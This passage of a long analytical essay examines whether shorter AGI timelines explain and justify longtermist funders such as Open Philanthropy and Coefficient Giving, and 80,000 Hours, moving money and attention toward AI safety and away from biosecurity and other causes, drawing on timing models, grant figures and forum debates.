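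AI was part of Coefficient Giving's stated reason for funding biosecurity. When it invited proposals in spring 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) warned that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons. Its *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* (2026) named viruses engineered with AI tools among the worst biological threats, along with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* (2026), which draws on the thinking of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, argues that the field is in or near a transitional period when work does an unusual amount of good. Faster AI progress thus gives Coefficient Giving an argument for raising both its AI and biosecurity budgets, which may be one reason they have grown almost in step since 2024.

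Staffing remained the tightest limit on spending. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by one of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers, estimates that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and that failing to fill a post usually leaves such money unspent for another year. As their timelines shortened, the writer's colleagues had closed an open call for proposals to make time for founding new organisations, which takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications. Shorter timelines can therefore hold spending down for a while by shifting staff to grants that take more of their time.

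A commenter who sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that the shortage was so severe. He could name five organisations that would each use another $10 million well, and his fund moves millions of dollars after a month or two of work by temporary recruits. The grantmaker replied that some organisations wanted a wider range of donors, others could use more money but not well enough to meet the funder's standards, and some were waiting in the queue. The queue supports the claim of a shortage, but the other answers suggest that the funder's standards also kept spending down.

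### How far to trust the stated reasons

People do not always know why they changed their minds, as Cotra acknowledged when she listed her own possible biases, and public statements have purposes besides explaining decisions. A recruitment post has to sound urgent. A funder explaining why it is spending more this year will naturally mention a date, since a danger that has existed since 2015 does not explain why spending should rise now. Public statements may also omit private influences. Berger wrote in 2024 that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved and that some decisions would now reflect their views, so their undocumented preferences could outweigh any written argument.

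The most credible statements are those that were inconvenient for the speaker, such as Cotra's remark that her forecast would hardly change funding and Berger's admission that he had underrated AI. For other statements, the best check is whether the stated reason predicts what happened.

### Three explanations compared

Urgency, a higher conditional risk and looser limits on money, staff and projects each predict a different pattern.

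| Explanation | Rankings | Timing | Ratio of AI to biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | AI gains most among people who look only a decade or two ahead | Spending rises after dates fall, perhaps with a delay for hiring | Rises as dates fall, then levels off when they do |
| Higher conditional risk | AI gains even among people who look at the whole century | Spending follows new views of the danger, whatever the dates | Rises even if dates stay put |
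| Looser limits | No change | Spending follows new money, staff and projects | Rises if AI had more good work waiting for funds |
| What happened | AI was at or near the top before 2020 | Largest dollar increases in 2025 and 2026 | About 1–2 in early 2022, about 5 since 2024 |

The rankings favour looser limits as an explanation. 80,000 Hours already ranked AI first. In 2020, leaders of effective altruist organisations wanted about three times as much spending on AI as on biosecurity, though actual spending on the two was nearly equal. Berger told Smith that the original case for AI had been "a low probability, but a really big outcome". People could put AI first on that basis without expecting short timelines.

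The timing of the dollar increases also fits looser limits better than urgency. Open Philanthropy hired in 2023 and early 2024, and Coefficient Giving made its largest increases after a new technical team started work and other donors appeared. Urgency fits this timing only if it took two or three years to affect spending. The evidence for urgency is stronger in 2026, when the funder listed shorter timelines first among its reasons.

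The ratio is the best evidence for urgency, because it rose after the forecasts fell and levelled off when they did. The increase from 1 to 5.6 is about two and a half doublings. About 1.6 of those would have brought spending to the 3-to-1 split that leaders wanted in 2020. Later changes in their views can therefore explain at most roughly a third of the increase, a little under one doubling. Cotra's revised dates would be enough to account for all of that third.

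This estimate could be too high or too low. The 2024 ratio might be much lower than 5.6 under a consistent definition of AI funding, in which case there may be nothing left over to explain. On the other hand, leaders had wanted a 3-to-1 split for years without getting it, and shorter timelines may have led the largest funder to hire enough people to reach it. In that case, urgency would also explain part of the move toward that split.

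Other events explain less of the shift. The FTX collapse raised AI's share of all longtermist money by removing a large biosecurity donor, but it gave Open Philanthropy no special reason to favour AI. The political opening of 2023 made AI policy grants more promising, as Berger said, but AI grants kept growing even as governments' interest in AI safety weakened in 2024. If COVID-19 had a strong effect, it should have drawn money towards biosecurity, and none of these decision-makers mentioned it when they explained the shift.

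Of the possible explanations, a rise in conditional risk has the least support in what people said. Carlsmith raised his risk estimate in 2022 by more than his timelines could explain, and Beckstead thought Carlsmith's earlier overall estimate was perhaps somewhat low. But estimates within Open Philanthropy had long varied widely. In an informal survey in about 2021, four of its staff put the chance that AI acting against people's intentions would drastically reduce the value of the future at 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. No funder or adviser named a rise in conditional risk as the reason for a new budget. Berger's phrase "more transformative outcomes" comes closest, but it could mean outcomes that are sooner, larger or more dangerous.

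Urgency very probably helped cause the shift, with perhaps a 90% chance that AI's share would have grown more slowly without it. It was probably the main cause of the change at 80,000 Hours. For the funders, it seems to account for roughly a quarter to a third of AI's gain relative to biosecurity between 2019 and 2024. That fraction is a low-confidence estimate because it depends on a crude survey and a change in how the grants were counted. Looser limits on staff, money and projects explain most of the growth in dollars up to 2025. That conclusion is firmer because decision-makers described those limits repeatedly and spending rose as they eased. In 2026, shorter timelines coincided with the expected wave of donors, and we can't tell from the public statements how much each contributed.

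## Whether an earlier date justified spending more on AI

Shorter timelines probably moved some longtermist money to AI, but that doesn't mean the shift was justified. An earlier date leaves less time for safety work, which makes each year of it more valuable, but it also leaves less time for a grant to have an effect. A funder who expected AGI next year would have little reason to found a research institute. Several years before timelines shortened, researchers at Oxford studied when to spend money on an uncertain danger, and their answers depend on the kind of work funded.

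### Why work on a distant danger might wait

In a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord argued that people are "nearsighted" about the future. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safe may then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. So, other things being equal, a year of work is worth more the later it comes.

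Some kinds of work are worth more when done early. The sooner a movement discovers that it is heading in the wrong direction, the more the discovery helps. Making people or organisations more capable is also worth more early, because they have longer to use the improvement. Work that attracts more people and money can compound, and Ord thought that an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, though he was least certain about how early such research needs to start.

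Ord found it plausible that research on a specific danger had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that the same effort spent on growth or a better sense of direction had ten times as much value. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. With 25 years or more to go, he suggested that the best career advice might change over the decades from building the movement, to gathering flexible money and influence, to specialist technical work. Expecting AGI sooner moves everyone further along that sequence. On Ord's argument, shorter timelines are therefore mainly a reason to change the kind of work, and perhaps secondarily the amount.

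### Hedging against an early arrival

Ord later added a postscript about an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt, which starts from uncertainty about when AI will arrive. If it arrives late, many people in a richer world will have had decades to work on its safety. If it arrives early, only people working now can help, so each supplies a larger share of the total effort. Because extra work on a problem usually has diminishing returns, a year of work does more good in the early case.

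Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. "Early" means human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and "late" means it arrives in the following 50 years.

value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = (chance of early ÷ chance of late) × (relevance of early work ÷ relevance of late work) × (total resources if late ÷ total resources if early)

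The last term, for resources, comes from assuming logarithmic returns, as Berger later did, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the total amount of work. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from a few colleagues. The medians were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that late AI would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these makes work on early AI about three times as valuable as work on late AI.

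His second model favors work on late AI instead, because work done today attracts more work later, and late AI leaves decades for that growth. With the same estimates, work on late AI is 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models. His colleagues' answers varied so much that using one person's instead of another's could reverse the result, and he concluded only that people were probably doing too little about early AI.

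Cotton-Barratt was asking how to divide effort within AI safety, but his reasoning also helps to value AI work as a whole under Cotra's forecasts. Suppose a grant would help whether transformative AI arrives by 2036 or between 2036 and 2050, but is worth a tenth as much in the later case because ten times as much safety work will have happened. On Cotra's 2020 dates, the grant's value is 0.15 + 0.35 ÷ 10, or 0.185. On her 2022 dates it is 0.35 + 0.25 ÷ 10, or 0.375. The value doubles although the chance of arrival by 2050 rises only from 50% to 60%, because the probability has moved into years for which few people will have prepared. If the later case gets only three times as much work, the value rises by about 60%. Under either assumption, a longtermist who counted the whole period to 2050 had more reason to act on Cotra's update than the rise in total risk suggests.

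### How fast to spend

Neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt proposed a budget. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated one for all AI risk funders, treating them as a single funder with $4 billion. In their model, unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Each year the funder can buy research, meaning knowledge about safety and people who can produce it, or influence over the companies and governments that control AI.

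Both purchases bring diminishing returns. Twice as much spending on research in a year adds only 1.23 times as much research, and the figure for influence is 1.15. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as AI changes. Influence loses half its value in less than three years, and it gets more expensive as others compete for it. Together, research and influence make up the funder's preparedness, and the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The value of a spending plan is a sum over all future years:

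value = sum of (chance that AGI arrives that year) × (chance of success with the preparedness reached by then) × (discount for other catastrophes)

The discount rate is 2% a year. A computer searches for the plan with the highest value, and the table gives the average share of the money that this plan spends each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
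|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

An earlier date raises the best spending rate in every row, but by very different amounts. Moving the median from 2050 to 2030 multiplies that rate by less than two if the problem is easy and by at least five if it is hard. When the problem is hard, a funder with decades left does best by saving until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but eight years is too short for that. The best rate is highest for a hard problem with a 2030 date, yet the best plan there is only 12% better than spending a steady 4% a year, compared with 39% better in the medium case.

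Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at 3% a year or less, below every rate in the table. Their conclusion that funders were spending too little therefore did not depend on short timelines, though the size of the shortfall did. Open Philanthropy's public grants for AI safety in 2023 came to $46 million, a little over 1% of the $4 billion.

By then the $4 billion figure was out of date. Cook and Corlouer had derived it from a pool of wealth that was more than half Bankman-Fried's fortune, and they published in October 2022, less than three weeks before FTX went bankrupt. If half the money disappeared, the 2023 grants were still only 2% to 3% of what remained. But a funder with far less money does better to save a larger share of it, so the collapse also weakened the case for high spending rates.

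The model's inputs, around 40 of them, are guesses too. Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it poorly represents safety research done by people the funder doesn't pay, which matters most if AGI is far away. They also assumed that returns to spending stay the same over time, although they knew that real funders were short of people to assess projects. The funder in the model cares only about AGI, so the results don't show which other causes should give up money.

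### When sooner means more now

An earlier date is a good reason to spend more money now only under certain conditions:

- The work must pay off before the date.
- The field must be able to use the extra money well.
- Work done now must still be useful when AGI arrives.

The last condition gets easier to meet as the date approaches, while the other two get harder. Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. If AGI comes from the successors of those models within a few years, much more of the research should apply.

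An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose the AI safety field has done five years' worth of work at its present pace and adds another year's worth every year. By Cotton-Barratt's rule, the value of a small grant is inversely proportional to the total work done before AGI arrives. One grant founds an institute that achieves nothing for two years, then builds up evenly to its full effect in year ten. Another pays for a safety test that is ready within a year. Each grant's value is set at 1 if AGI is 30 years away.

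| Years until AGI | Field's total work by then | Share of the institute's effect that comes in time | Value of the institute | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 25 | 100% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 15 | 100% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 11 | 50% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 25% | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 0% | 0 | 5.0 |

As the date of AGI moves closer, the institute gains value until AGI is ten years away, then loses value. With AGI four years away, it is worth no more than with AGI thirty years away. The test keeps gaining value as the date moves closer, and it would gain faster if the table accounted for a test written for today's models being useless in 30 years.

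In August 2022, Cotra's median moved from 28 years away to 18, a range in which both kinds of grant gain value in the table. The earlier date therefore justified spending more on AI at that point, as long as the money could reach good projects. The late-2026 median on the strict Metaculus question is less than three and a half years away, and someone who took that as the actual date should stop founding institutes that are slow to start.

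But a funder should allow for dates before and after the median. One who gives equal chances to AI arriving in 4, 10 and 30 years would value the institute at 1.4 and the test at 2.4. Slow projects are still worthwhile under that much uncertainty, but their value falls relative to quick ones.

The condition about absorbing money failed most clearly, since Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to spend as much as it already wanted to. It could fail for another reason if AGI is very near. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, the field could hardly use tens of billions of dollars well, because it would have no time to start projects and train researchers. Money would achieve more in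 the later cases, partly because funders might be able to hire large numbers of trustworthy AI researchers for a while before AI becomes superhuman.

Forethought concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most effect if this automation is two to ten years away. Within that range, people who can do the work themselves have the most influence if it is closer to two years away, and funders if it is closer to ten. Work on making the future go well after a takeover has been avoided does best if there are more than ten years left. Forethought calls the note rough and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods, but its conclusion about funders agrees with the example of the institute. Funders' money becomes more valuable when a forecast moves from 2045 to 2035, but may not when it moves from 2035 to 2027.

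### Planning for the dates that people can influence

Funders often plan for a date other than the one they think most likely. They value a grant by multiplying the probability of each date by the grant's leverage, Forethought's term for how much good it would do if that date were right. Cotton-Barratt made an early version of this argument. A funder whose median estimate for AGI is 2050 can sensibly make most of its grants for the case where AGI comes by 2036, if its grants would make the most difference in that case.

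Leverage is much harder to estimate than probability, so people can use it to justify whichever date suits them. Forethought disputes the common view that very short timelines offer the most leverage. Short timelines are more neglected and riskier, but longer ones give funders time to build their resources and understand the problem better. Forethought also estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% better in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a sudden arrival of advanced AI makes it easier for a few people to seize power. By that estimate, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do more good by focusing on the earlier date.

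In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Ord warned against wishful thinking about when AGI will arrive. He compared a government that picks the credible date it likes best to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He had in mind ministers who would prefer AGI to be far off, but his rule that planners must respect every plausible outcome applies equally to people who plan only for early AGI. He thought governments should hedge more against early arrival. People already working on AI risk were hedging strongly, and he worried that some had gone further and were betting on early arrival.

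Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within three years, and a grant would do five times as much good in that case as in any other. The early case then accounts for 0.1 × 5 out of a total of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1, or a little over a third of the grant's expected value. That is a good reason to hedge by giving early arrival over three times as much attention as its probability alone would suggest, but not to bet on it by ignoring the other cases, which account for nearly two-thirds of the value.

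Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He once thought there was no time to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He had the same doubt before writing *The Precipice*, which he now counts among the best things he has done. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be the best about half the time after considering them.

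A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* made a good case for leaning toward early dates anyway, arguing that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AGI comes soon. This is true of a safety test or a trained researcher, but less true of public warnings. Ord expected that when 2027 passed without a transformation, people would discredit those who had named that year, and Cotton-Barratt had worried in 2015 that too much confidence in an early date would make it harder to get attention for a later one.

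### The charge that Open Philanthropy moved too slowly

Ord worried that people had gone too far in planning for early AGI, but Yudkowsky (2025) complained that the largest funder had not gone nearly far enough. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025, he asked insiders to refute what he had been saying about Open Philanthropy in private. He believed that until ChatGPT, two mistaken opinions had controlled its grants: that the median date for AGI was at least 30 years off, and that the chance of AI ruin was 10% or lower. He considered Cotra's 2020 report and Carlsmith's 5% estimate typical, and thought Open Philanthropy had used its prestige to promote both at the expense of better judgement. He recalled staff telling him to expect roughly these views to decide whether it would fund his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute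 (MIRI). He wanted to know whether anybody who disagreed had controlled substantial money, not just whether staff had been free to disagree.

Several replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accepted part of its description of Open Philanthropy's views but denied that those views had affected the grants. One commenter, who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI while Open Philanthropy was funding it, agreed that a 30-year median timeline and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarized the funder's views in about 2020. But he thought these views had made little difference to grants for technical research, because grantmakers nearly always prefer to act on shorter timelines, where they have more influence. Another commenter thought most of the AI safety money had targeted shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described, citing Karnofsky's 2016 statement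 that a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years was one reason for giving AI such a high priority.

Other replies concerned who had believed what:

- Ord had run an exercise in 2017 in which eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, himself included, drew their probability curves for AGI. The middle of their median dates was 2034, which undercuts Yudkowsky's complaint about Oxford.
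- MacAskill thought he had been wrong about timelines himself, but his impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did.
- Karnofsky wrote in August 2022, before ChatGPT, that he had little sympathy for anybody who was highly confident that AI would or would not take over, meaning odds below 10% or above 90%.
- An engineer who had worked on Davidson's forecast said in the same exchange that its basic model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, had existed since at least December 2021.
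- Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had written separately, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, that the organisation had no single view, and that his own had been very pessimistic since 2010.

The replies didn't satisfy Yudkowsky. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit who tells the passengers of a sinking ship that there is a 10% chance of it going down within a week. He thought grantees tend to write harmful papers when a funder tells them that AI is probably distant and probably survivable, but that it would like some papers just in case. He also thought Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for arguments against its views had predictably rewarded only arguments for later dates and lower risk. The two awards described earlier, for the argument about financial markets and for the superforecaster tournament, fit that pattern.

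Some participants doubted that events had settled who was right. Matthew Barnett still expected transformative AI in about 2045, using Cotra's demanding definition of an economy that grows ten times as fast. Another commenter inferred from Yudkowsky's public remarks, including a 2017 bet, that his median date for AI that could kill everybody was 2028 to 2030. On that basis, Yudkowsky's forecast will turn out better than Cotra's only if such AI arrives before about 2037. Yudkowsky answered that he had mainly said nobody knew the date, and that Cotra's dates were too late.

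The evidence supports the replies to Yudkowsky about how Open Philanthropy chose its grants. Karnofsky's public 2016 statement describes a funder that gave AI priority because it might arrive early. Most of the other evidence is recollection, much of it from people who had worked with the funder or taken its money. Yudkowsky also has an interest, because he led an organisation that received less money from the funder than he had hoped. One participant's recollection partly supports him. By this account, people close to Open Philanthropy at a private talk in 2018 wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without also concluding that it was dangerous. If that is accurate, people close to the funder let the public expect AI later than some of them did.

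Yudkowsky's criticism is more convincing when applied to the speed of Open Philanthropy's growth. Open Philanthropy chose grants as if AGI might come by 2036, but it hired grantmakers as if AGI would come later, and Berger has since said that its technical safety funding grew too slowly. Long timelines may well have contributed to that, even if they never led it to reject a grant.

The harm from the delay depends on what faster spending would have achieved. Extra money for technical research in 2018 might have done little. Berger was disappointed by the early technical grants, and researchers could not run many useful experiments until they had more capable models, which is the nearsightedness that Ord described in 2014. But Ord's argument supports training grantmakers and founding organisations early, and a shortage of grantmakers and organisations held back spending for years afterwards.

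### Doubts about the size of the prize

The arguments about timing all assume that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that high estimates of the risk tend to weaken that assumption. He started from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of ending in an existential catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r) ÷ r, which is 9v if the risk is 10% per century and 4v if it is 20%.

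In this model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, however high the risk is. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but it also makes humanity less likely to survive later centuries, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century. Longtermists can avoid this conclusion by supposing that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to almost nothing, though Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall this way.

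An earlier AGI date doesn't quite fit the simple model, because it raises the risk in this century but not in later ones. If this century's risk doubles from 10% to 20% and every later century stays at 10%, halving this century's risk is worth twice as much as before. So an earlier date is still a reason to spend more on AI, even if Thorstad's argument is right. But the benefit isn't astronomical, since removing the whole 20% would be worth two centuries rather than millions of years. Some longtermists answer that safe AGI would end the time of perils by helping to prevent other catastrophes, but that depends on a further claim about what AGI would do.

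Somebody who shares Thorstad's doubts can still care about AI risk for the sake of people now alive. An earlier date strengthens that case because more of them will still be living when AGI arrives, but the case also depends heavily on the size of the danger. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everybody alive, the expected toll would be about 800 million people. At Fodor's estimate of 0.0005%, it would be about 40,000, roughly as many as malaria kills in a month, and no change in the date of AGI would make AI risk a leading cause to fund.

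## Whether an earlier date justified spending less on pandemics and other causes

A good reason to spend more money or time on AI is a reason to spend less on other causes only if the total can't grow. Coefficient Giving's total grew, and its biosecurity grants grew along with its AI grants. 80,000 Hours had limited staff time, so its new work on AI displaced new work on almost everything else.

Two claims could justify spending less on pandemics and other causes, and people often confuse them. The first is that a grant for pandemic preparedness does as much good as it ever did, but a grant for AI safety does more. The second is that the pandemic grant itself does less good than it used to, because AI will soon solve the problem, kill everybody, or change the world so much that the plan no longer makes sense.

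### What a short timeline adds to each claim

AI could deserve priority over other causes even if AGI were far away, because the stakes are so high. An earlier date strengthens that case.

How much AI undercuts a project depends on whether the project's benefits arrive before AI makes them unnecessary. Suppose a grant's benefits arrive evenly over 20 years, and only a fifth of those that arrive after AGI still matter. If AGI comes in year 15, the grant keeps 75% + 25% × 0.2, or 80% of its value. If AGI comes in year 5, it keeps 25% + 75% × 0.2, or 40%. An insecticide-treated bed net lasts about three years, so it keeps all of its value in both cases. Because an earlier date affects projects so differently, it is risky to write off a whole cause at once.

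### Whether AI would make other work pointless

The most familiar version of the undercutting claim assumes that AGI goes well. A safe, superhuman AI could quickly eradicate malaria and end factory farming, so there seems little point in working slowly on these problems now. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. At that rate, about three million people would die during a five-year wait, and existing programmes could save some of them. Some people also object that, by the same logic, nobody should work on AI safety because AI would solve that too. But the argument assumes that AI is already safe, and somebody has to make it safe.

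A better reply is that delivering a solution is often harder than inventing it. Effective HIV drugs have existed for decades, yet patients still go without them when governments stop paying for clinics and deliveries. Using AI to design a better drug wouldn't remove that obstacle. Factory farming is harder to judge. Sceptics first argued that cheap lab-grown meat would take years to scale up even after AI had worked out how to make it. Others answered that AI could design more efficient processes, investors would have far more money, and companies could build many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years. This is a convincing argument that the plants could be built quickly, but it's still unclear whether people would eat the meat or legislators would allow it. Meat companies could also use AI to make conventional farming cheaper.

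Whether AI will make a project unnecessary depends on which obstacles the project faces, whether AI is good at removing them, and whether the project's opponents will also have AI. No one is using AI to hinder malaria control, but pandemic defence has opponents who could use it.

Another version of the argument assumes that AGI goes badly. If AI kills everybody, no vaccine or bed net will have mattered in the long run. This lowers the value of other work only in proportion to the probability that it happens. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, at least 90% of the value remains, while someone who thinks that AI will almost certainly kill everybody would find very little left beyond the benefits that come before then. Nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, but few people conclude that all other work should stop. To a longtermist, the date of extinction matters less here than its probability,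 because extinction in either 2035 or 2095 would prevent the distant future that a longtermist hopes to protect by preventing pandemics. For somebody who cares about people alive today, a later date preserves more of the benefit.

The remaining version is that if AI will change economies, laws and values in ways nobody can foresee, perhaps other causes should save their money and wait. This makes some sense for projects that take decades. But a field that stops work loses its experts, and it would have nobody to restart it when the new world becomes clearer. Some knowledge should also stay useful after the change, such as what makes animals suffer or how a virus spreads through the air. Forecasts of total transformation have failed before. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism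 or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons still mattered after the atomic bomb.

Uncertainty about the future also counts against much AI work, since research on today's models may be of little use if AGI is decades away. Anyone who dismisses a pandemic project because nobody knows what the world will look like should apply the same standard to an AI safety project.

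MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, regards AI as a set of predictions about the world that bear on almost every cause, and thinks it is a mistake to treat it as one cause among several. For instance, a global health funder who expects AGI soon could work on how poor countries will share in the gains. MacAskill wants the effective altruism movement to continue its work on global health, farm animals and pandemics, and to add neglected subjects such as the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems.

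### Why outweighing is the stronger argument

Someone who puts AI first can accept all of these replies. Bed nets and vaccine stockpiles may be as valuable as ever, but a person choosing where to work wants to know whether something else would do much more good. People attached to their present work may find it more comfortable to ask whether that work is still useful.

Defenders of other causes argue that AI probably doesn't outweigh every other project, since a large campaign on factory farming or climate change might do enormous good in an area where AI will help little. They also argue that AI makes some projects more valuable, so a ranking made without AI in mind underrates some projects and overrates others. Their opponents doubt that AI often makes projects more valuable. They argue that a project that looked excellent before anyone thought about AI will rarely look much better afterwards,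 so anyone who says it does should have to show why. That seems a fair default, though there is a good case for treating biosecurity as an exception.

On a middle view, AI lowers the value of other work by perhaps 50% to 90%, which could still justify moving a lot of money. But no single discount can be right for all projects, as the bed net and the 20-year grant show.

Berger's assumption of logarithmic returns allows a rough estimate of the amounts, because it implies that a funder does best by dividing its budget in proportion to each cause's importance. The table starts from the 3-to-1 split between AI and biosecurity that leaders of effective altruist organisations wanted in 2020, then multiplies AI's importance by 2.3, the factor by which Cotra's 2022 dates raised the risk from AI by 2036.

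| What has changed since 2020 | AI : biosecurity | Biosecurity's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 : 1 | 25% |
| AI is 2.3 times as important | 6.9 : 1 | 13% |
| The same, and AI halves the value of biosecurity work | 6.9 : 0.5 | 7% |
| The same, but AI doubles the value of biosecurity work | 6.9 : 2 | 22% |

In 2024 and 2025 biosecurity received about 15% of what Coefficient Giving committed to the two causes, which is close to the second row. Outweighing alone can therefore justify roughly the split that the funder chose, even if pandemic work had not become less useful. This result is only as reliable as the crude survey it starts from, and it depends on counting risk up to 2036. If risk is counted up to 2050 instead, Cotra's new dates raise AI risk by only a fifth, and biosecurity should get about 22%.

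A smaller share doesn't have to mean less money. If a funder doubles its budget and cuts biosecurity's share from 25% to 13%, biosecurity gets about as much money as before. An earlier date gives a funder with a fixed budget a reason to cut pandemic work, and a funder with a growing budget a reason to expand it more slowly than AI work.

### How AI changes the value of pandemic work

Governments can do much biosecurity work within a few years, such as buying protective equipment or starting to sequence waste water, and this work would lose little value on most AI timelines. A vaccine research programme that needs 15 years could lose more, because AI may do the same research before the programme finishes.

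AI may also increase the danger these projects guard against, perhaps two to five times by the biosecurity experts' estimate for human-caused epidemics. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues that the worst biological risks are mostly engineered, since natural diseases evolve to reproduce rather than to kill, and that preventing attacks at their source won't be enough. In 2026, Coefficient Giving accordingly invited proposals both for stopping engineered threats from emerging and for responding better if prevention fails.

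AI can make some biosecurity projects much more useful and others much less useful. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten would-be attackers knows how to make a biological weapon and half of them could get the ingredients, so 5% could succeed. A control that halves access to the ingredients lowers this to 2.5%. If AI raises the share who know the method to half, 25% could succeed without the control and 12.5% with it, so the same control now stops five times as many people. Keeping dangerous methods secret becomes less useful, because an attacker could get the method from an AI.

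Early AGI could still weaken the case for pandemic work as a whole if safe AGI would protect the world from pandemics, because the danger would then last only until AGI arrived. At the 0.033% a year that Ord's estimate implies, the risk over 30 years is 1%. If AGI arrives in 10 years instead and AI doubles the yearly risk in the meantime, the total is 0.67%. If AI multiplies the yearly risk by five, it is about 1.7%. An earlier date could therefore leave more or less pandemic risk to prevent, depending on how much AI helps attackers before it helps defenders and on whether AGI would end the danger at all. In both examples the yearly risk rises, which favours defences that are ready soon over those that take decades.

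### What 80,000 Hours gave up

An organisation that people trust for advice on many causes may be harder to rebuild than a biosecurity budget, which a funder can raise the next year. This was a common worry in the comments on Bowerman's announcement that 80,000 Hours would focus on AGI. One commenter, who was otherwise excited by the new direction, wrote that newer and smaller projects could not soon replace 13 years of refinement, search rankings and community trust. She would have preferred to start a new AI organisation under a different name and keep at least a lean version of the old service. An organiser of a student group at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice.

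A commenter who worked full-time on AI and largely accepted longtermism agreed that timelines had shortened, but did not think it obvious that the case for AGI as an existential risk had become stronger. He thought this left enough uncertainty for a central organisation to keep supporting several causes. He cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on the cause they cared about most. Narrowing to AI could therefore reduce the number of people who eventually work on it, since some of them arrive through global health or animal welfare.

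Staff replied that 80,000 Hours had been moving in this direction for years, so it had no separate non-AI division to spin off. Arden Koehler, who ran its website, said that building a new organisation would take a lot of time when the shift felt urgent, and that being impartial between causes meant putting the most pressing one first. When 80,000 Hours was later criticised for treating the question of how to do the most good as closed, Koehler answered that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal to aim at. This is a fair description, but an intermediate goal needs checking more often when it rests on a forecast.

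Jakob Lohmar, another commenter, argued that there should be one organisation giving advice across causes and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. A reply pointed out that 80,000 Hours was also unusually able to give AI advice, so the choice should depend on which gap others could fill more easily. Probably Good, a careers service that covers many causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers already existed. Coefficient Giving has since nearly tripled the money available for its effective giving and careers fund, from 2025 to 2026, and Probably Good is among the grantees. That makes the gap in advice across causes easier to fill, although funding can't quickly reproduce the audience that 80,000 Hours had built.

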